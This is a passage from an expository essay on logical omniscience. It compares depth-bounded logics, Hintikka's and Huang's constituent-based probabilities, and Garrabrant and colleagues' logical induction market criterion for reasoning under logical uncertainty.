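C holds either way, so she can drop the assumption and keep C. The inferential depth is 1. It would be 2 if she instead had four premises: C is true if A and B are both true, if only A is, if only B is, and if neither is. Assuming something about A would not be enough, so she would have to make a second assumption, about B, inside the first.

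Sudoku illustrates the difference. The digits already on the grid determine each new one in an easy puzzle, but in a hard puzzle a player may have to pencil in a 5, work out what follows, and then try the alternative.

For any fixed depth, a computer can decide in polynomial time whether a conclusion follows. At depth 0, the number of steps grows only with the square of the problem's length. The time required rises with each level, as expected if full propositional logic is intractable. *Semantics and proof-theory of depth bounded Boolean logics* (2013) describes the levels as converging on classical propositional logic. Every valid argument appears at some level, because n nested assumptions are enough to settle the truth of n basic sentences. This amounts to working through the truth table.

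Depth-bounded logics also separate understanding from reasoning ability. Hintikka tied competence to the number of draws needed to understand a sentence, and Jago's dilemma relies on that link. In these logics, the rules for "and", "or", "if" and "not" are simple and the same at every level, so a beginner and an expert can understand the axioms of a theory equally well and differ only in how many nested assumptions they can manage.

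At depth 0, a person with no premises can't derive anything, not even "A or not A". To derive that, she needs to suppose first that A is true and then that it is false. The approach therefore has the odd result that this familiar tautology counts as more informative than a long chain of simple steps.

### Adding the quantifiers

*Towards Depth-Bounded Natural Deduction for Classical First-Order Logic* (D'Agostino, Larese and Modgil, 2021) combines this measure with Hintikka's idea that informative arguments introduce new individuals. It too uses an urn, this time for individuals not yet considered, and a box for those already under discussion. At depth 0, a proof may involve no more individuals than we need to think of to understand the premises.

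"Everyone admires someone" involves two individuals, an arbitrary person and someone that person admires. To conclude that everyone admires someone who admires someone, we need a third, so the inference is not of depth 0. Counted this way, the premises of the ink argument together involve four individuals, and the proof needs five.

The difficulty with the ink argument was that we could prove a result about green arrows first and then reuse it, so that no step involved more than three points. The new rules block this at depth 0 by not letting a person take a quantified sentence she has built up in the proof and apply it to individuals again. The count therefore depends less on how she divides up the argument, although she must first put the premises into a standard form that fixes how many variables they contain.

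In the extended system, whether an inference holds at a given depth is decidable, but its designers claim polynomial time only for the propositional case. *Extending Depth-Bounded Reasoning to First-order Logic* (D'Agostino, Larese and Modgil, 2025) develops the approach further, again with a hierarchy of approximations and rules of proof. As with Hintikka's constituents, there can be no general way to calculate in advance what depth an inference requires.

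### Omniscience at each level

A knower in a depth-bounded logic still knows everything that follows at her level. Inferential depth measures how deeply assumptions are nested, not how long the argument is. Suppose someone knows A₁ and a million conditionals leading from A₁ to A₂, from A₂ to A₃, and so on. The last sentence in the chain follows at depth 0, so she knows it, even if deriving it would take her weeks. At depth 1 she also has the benefit of every useful single assumption, including those that never occurred to her. For example, a sudoku player who has once solved a puzzle by tentatively pencilling in a digit is treated as having tried every such digit in every other puzzle she has read.

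This is a weaker form of logical omniscience, and it is hard to avoid in any theory that describes knowledge by rules. If a person's knowledge always includes the result of one more easy step, it includes the results of a million such steps. We could limit the number of steps, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is doubtful that the length of a proof corresponds well to how obvious its conclusion is. A long calculation may be routine, and a short proof may depend on an idea that takes years to find.

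How much the weaker form matters depends on the knower. "Everything that follows at depth 1" reasonably describes what a computer program can find out if left to run, and propositional depth-bounded logics limit the work involved. But the phrase is a poor description of what a person knows at a particular moment. She may be able to take every step in a proof and still not know the conclusion, because she has not yet taken them.

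## Logical uncertainty and logical induction

Someone can have an opinion about how a proof will come out before working through it. In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) describe being tempted to become more confident in the twin prime conjecture, which says that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by exactly 2, after Yitang Zhang proved that infinitely many pairs lie within a fixed distance of each other. They wanted to know how much more confident they should be. Standard probability theory does not settle this, because it requires logical omniscience, as the standard logic of knowledge does.

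Any probabilities that obey the usual axioms, including Carnap and Bar-Hillel's logical probabilities, give every logical truth a probability of 1 and make B at least as probable as A whenever A implies B. Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If the claim is true, it follows from basic arithmetic, so a reasoner who obeys the axioms must be at least as sure of it as of 1 + 1 = 2. Doubt about such claims is called logical uncertainty. We can remove it just by thinking, unlike doubt about how a coin landed.

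The standard defence of the axioms is that anyone who breaks them will accept a "Dutch book", a set of bets that is bound to lose money. But the philosopher Ellery Eells noted that a bookmaker can also make such a book by knowing one logical fact that the customer does not. Suppose a mathematician pays 10 cents for a ticket worth $1 if the digit is a 7, and the bookmaker has already worked out that it is a 3. The mathematician is certain to lose, but she has not been unreasonable.

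Ian Hacking's "Slightly More Realistic Personal Probability" (1967) was an early attempt to relax the probability axioms. Such approaches allow B to be less probable than A until the reasoner has proved that A implies B. Garrabrant and colleagues consider their own work similar in spirit but object that these proposals do not specify what the probabilities should be before the proof.

Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, and their interest in the question came from artificial intelligence. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), their shorter account of the same theory, explains what they wanted the theory for. An AI system may have to reason about what a computer program will do, or about its own beliefs and its effects on the world. Practical systems will take shortcuts, and the researchers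 expect such systems to be easier to make reliable if designers can relate the shortcuts to an ideal method known to behave well.

### Probabilities on Hintikka's tree

Hintikka's weights already provide probabilities of this kind. Huang develops them in *On Learning to Prove*, formalising a few pages of Hintikka's 1970 paper so that beliefs about which claims are likely to be true can guide a theorem prover.

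Huang allows any weights that add up to 1, provided each constituent's weight equals the total weight of its children in the tree. He calls the weights "reasonable" only if every constituent that is not trivially inconsistent has positive weight. He interprets Hintikka's reweighting rule as a local form of Bayesian updating, which redistributes the weight of eliminated constituents among the remaining ones in proportion to their existing weights.

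Equivalent sentences can then have different probabilities. In the earlier example with ten constituents, F had a probability of 0.4 and "F and G" had a probability of 0.3, although F implies G, which makes the two sentences equivalent. Once constituent 4 drops out, both have a probability of 1/3.

Huang proves that the probability of a sentence changes only finitely many times, then stays at its depth value. No algorithm can compute the number of changes in general, and some changes may move the probability away from its depth value. Suppose three constituents have the same parent and a weight of 1/3 each, and only the first is consistent. A sentence that allows the first and second but not the third is a logical truth, but its initial probability is 2/3. If the second constituent is found inconsistent before the third, half of its weight goes to the third, and the sentence's probability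 falls to 1/2. It rises to 1 only when the third is found inconsistent too.

The reweighting rule adjusts weights only after a refutation, but Huang suggests a way for a program to learn to anticipate refutations. In a two-player game, the players take turns either choosing a more detailed version of a constituent or challenging it as inconsistent, and a correct challenge wins. By playing against itself, a program might learn which constituents look inconsistent before it can refute them. Huang did not build such a program. No algorithm can judge every challenge correctly, so a real version would have to test constituents only up to some fixed depth.

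The larger obstacle is the space needed to store so many constituents, and Huang asks readers to treat the proposal as a thought experiment. One remedy he considers is to group constituents and treat each group as a single possibility. This saves space, but the prover may then be unable to prove some theorems.

Huang's *Elementary Logic in Linear Space* (2020) treats constituents as perpendicular directions in a space of "astronomic dimension". It also lets more evidence affect their weights. A prover with limited resources looks for refutations, while a second program checks sentences against known examples. Huang then divides a constituent's weight among its children based on the results, so those that fit a known example can gain weight before the others have been refuted.

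In the same paper, Huang calls deduction "entropic" because a conclusion allows at least as many constituents as the premises do together. This is Carnap and Bar-Hillel's old result that a conclusion excludes nothing the premises don't already exclude. Any increase in the number of constituents measures what someone loses by keeping only the conclusion and forgetting the premises, not what she gains by drawing the conclusion.

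### A market in mathematical claims

Logical induction treats a reasoner's probabilities as market prices, and the test is whether anyone could keep making money by trading at them. It does not start from a list of possible worlds.

A deductive process gives the reasoner a growing list of theorems. On day n, for example, the list might contain every theorem of Peano arithmetic with a proof of at most n characters. Each day the reasoner sets a price between $0 and $1 for every sentence. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 30 cents represents a probability of 30%.

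Traders buy and sell shares at these prices. A trader is a sequence of strategies, one for each day. It is efficiently computable if some program can produce the strategy for day n in time polynomial in n.

Many sentences are still unsettled on any given day, so we need a way to value a trader's shares. Garrabrant and colleagues value them separately in each "world", meaning each assignment of truth values that obeys propositional logic and makes all the theorems published so far true. The value of a trader's holdings in a world includes the money spent and received. The trader exploits the market if these values, taken over all days and each day's worlds, are bounded below but not above.

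Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" is always 50 cents, a trader buys one share every day, and the deductive process publishes the theorem on day 10. After nine days, the trader is down $4.50 in the worlds where the sentence is false. On day 10 the theorem rules out those worlds, and each share is worth $1 in every world that remains. The trader is $50 ahead by day 100 and continues to gain 50 cents a day, so it exploits the market.

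Traders can also profit from sentences that are never settled. Suppose the process publishes "A or B", but neither A nor B is provable. A trader that has bought ten shares in A at 20 cents and ten in B at 30 cents has spent $5. At least one of the two sentences is true in every remaining world, so the shares are worth at least $10.

The logical induction criterion requires that no efficiently computable trader can exploit the market, which means winning without limit while risking only a limited amount. A market that meets the criterion is called a logical inductor. The criterion is weaker than a ban on Dutch books, since a bookmaker who has worked out one digit of π can still win a bet.

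A sentence can also refer to the market itself, as in "The price of this sentence today is below 50 cents." If the price is below 50 cents, the sentence is true and traders should buy; otherwise it is false and they should sell. Traders who switched abruptly from buying to selling would leave no stable price, so the theory requires their orders to change continuously with prices. A trader that buys at one price and sells at another must then do neither at some price in between. A logical inductor's prices for a series of such sentences, one for each day, approach 50 cents.

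Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computable logical inductor exists for every deductive process. Their algorithm combines all the efficiently computable traders into one, adding more of them each day and giving each a limited budget. It then finds prices at which the combined trader can gain at most a tiny amount. If any single trader could exploit the market, the combined trader could too, so these prices keep every efficiently computable trader from exploiting it.

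### Confidence before proof

Most of the proofs show that a trader could exploit the prices if they lacked some good property. For example, the price of every sentence approaches a limit, because if a price kept falling below 40 cents and rising above 60, a trader could buy low and sell high forever.

The limiting prices obey the axioms of probability. The prices of theorems approach $1, and those of sentences the theory refutes approach $0. Sentences the theory neither proves nor refutes have limiting prices strictly between the two. A logical inductor is therefore logically omniscient about its theory only in the limit.

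The more striking results concern prices before a claim is proved. Suppose a program takes longer and longer to run on larger inputs, and its output is always 0, 1 or 2, although nobody can prove this in general. For each input n, we can quickly write down the claim "the output for n is 0, 1 or 2", but the deductive process may confirm it only long after day n. Even so, the price of the nth claim on day n approaches $1 as n grows. If it kept falling below, for example, 95 cents, a trader could buy a share each time, wait for the proof, and make at least 5 cents on each share.

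This holds for any sequence of theorems that a program can write down efficiently. Garrabrant and colleagues compare it to the mathematician G. H. Hardy learning to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan. After checking enough of Ramanujan's unproved formulas, Hardy could reasonably believe the next one before finding a proof.

A reasoner can also have sensible beliefs when there is no pattern to learn. An example is a sequence of claims of the form "the kth digit of π is a 7", where k grows so fast that the digits become infeasible to compute. Each claim is true or false, and its price will eventually approach $1 or $0. Until then, a logical inductor learns to price these claims at about 10 cents. This assumes that no efficient method, even one that uses the market's own prices, can pick out a group of these digits in which 7 is more or less common than one in ten. If the price stayed at 15 cents, a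 trader could sell a share in each claim and gain an average of 5 cents per share.

### How long it takes

These guarantees apply only in the long run. Changing the prices on any finite number of days does not affect whether a market meets the criterion, so a logical inductor could assign absurd probabilities for the first billion days. The criterion therefore sets no standard for how confident anyone should have been in the twin prime conjecture on the day Zhang's result appeared.

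No algorithm can compute how long to wait for every sentence. Suppose one could give, for any sentence and any level below $1, a deadline after which the price would stay above that level if the sentence were a theorem. We could then search for a proof and, at the same time, for a day past some level's deadline on which the price was below that level. Unprovable sentences have limiting prices below $1, so one search would always succeed. We could therefore decide which sentences of arithmetic are provable, which is impossible. Likewise, no algorithm can compute the depth to which we must expand one of Hintikka's constituents.

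Garrabrant and colleagues describe their algorithm as "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". They did not try to make it fast, and its running time depends on details they leave open. It also doesn't determine which questions are worth thinking about.

### What the two approaches share

Huang explicitly acknowledges his debt to Hintikka. He also compares his work with logical induction and thanks Garrabrant for feedback. He sees the two as having the same goal but opposite approaches. In logical induction, one starts with a market and proves that its prices converge, while Huang starts with an updating rule that converges by design.

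Hintikka's influence on logical induction is much harder to find. Garrabrant and colleagues cite his 1962 book for the principle that someone who knows something should know that she knows it, and they prove that a logical inductor learns what its own current probabilities are. They also list 1979 works by Hintikka and Rantala under game theory, without discussing them. Hintikka's work may well be his article on impossible worlds, since Huang cites a 1979 publication of his for that idea. Garrabrant and colleagues give the most credit to the Dutch book arguments and Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction.

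The resemblance is still close. The worlds used to value a trader's shares can violate the laws for "for all" and "there is" until the deductive process outputs a theorem that rules them out. Like the possibilities in Hintikka's theory of knowledge, they may contain contradictions that nobody has found yet. Both approaches also draw on Carnap, since Hintikka's constituents replaced Carnap's state descriptions, and Garrabrant and colleagues trace the demand that a reasoner should not be certain of an unproved claim to Carnap.

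### Where they differ

Hintikka's approach limits the reasoner by quantifier depth, while logical induction limits it by computing time. However, only the traders in logical induction have to run in polynomial time. The reasoner can take any finite amount of time to compute each day's prices.

Logical induction handles propositional reasoning better than Huang's tree does. On the tree, a propositional tautology is compatible with every constituent, so its probability is 1 from the start. The solution to a sudoku therefore gives no information to anyone who knows the rules and clues. A logical inductor can assign a tautology too low a probability on any particular day and correct it later. It can even give a sentence and its double negation different probabilities, although a trader could profit if the gap persisted.

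The theory can describe a reasoner who hasn't solved the sudoku, but its algorithm does more work than solving it would take. To keep traders within their budgets, the algorithm has to find out which truth assignments are consistent with the published theorems, and as described, it does this by trying them all. D'Agostino and Floridi considered this kind of truth-table work useless as a way of taking stock of what we know.

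Logical induction also better explains how a reasoner can learn about a sentence before it is proved. On Hintikka's tree, refuting one constituent can change the probabilities of other sentences, but the rule does not use patterns, and it can make a logical truth less probable, as the example with three constituents shows. Nothing in it would lead a reasoner to assign a probability of 1/10 to each possible value of a distant digit of π. Huang tries to address this with his game and his use of known examples, but neither has a guarantee like the one logical induction has for efficiently generated sequences of theorems.

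Hintikka's approach is better at measuring what a particular deduction achieves. Refuting constituent 4 lowered the surface information of "if F then G" from 0.15 bits to zero, and we can say exactly which possibility accounted for the change. Logical induction has no comparable measure, though we could try to build one from its prices. If a theorem is priced at 98 cents just before its proof appears, the proof would provide −log₂ 0.98, or about 0.03 bits. Learning that a distant digit of π is a 7 would provide about 3.3 bits if that claim had been priced at 10 cents.

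These figures make some sense, since confirming what everyone expected should count for less than settling an open question. But they depend on which logical inductor we choose, because two inductors can give the same theorem very different prices on the same day. Hintikka's figures also depend on a choice of weights, but once we have chosen the weights, we can trace a change in his figures to the constituents that a deduction removes. A day's change in price, by contrast, may reflect every theorem published that day and every trader's response.
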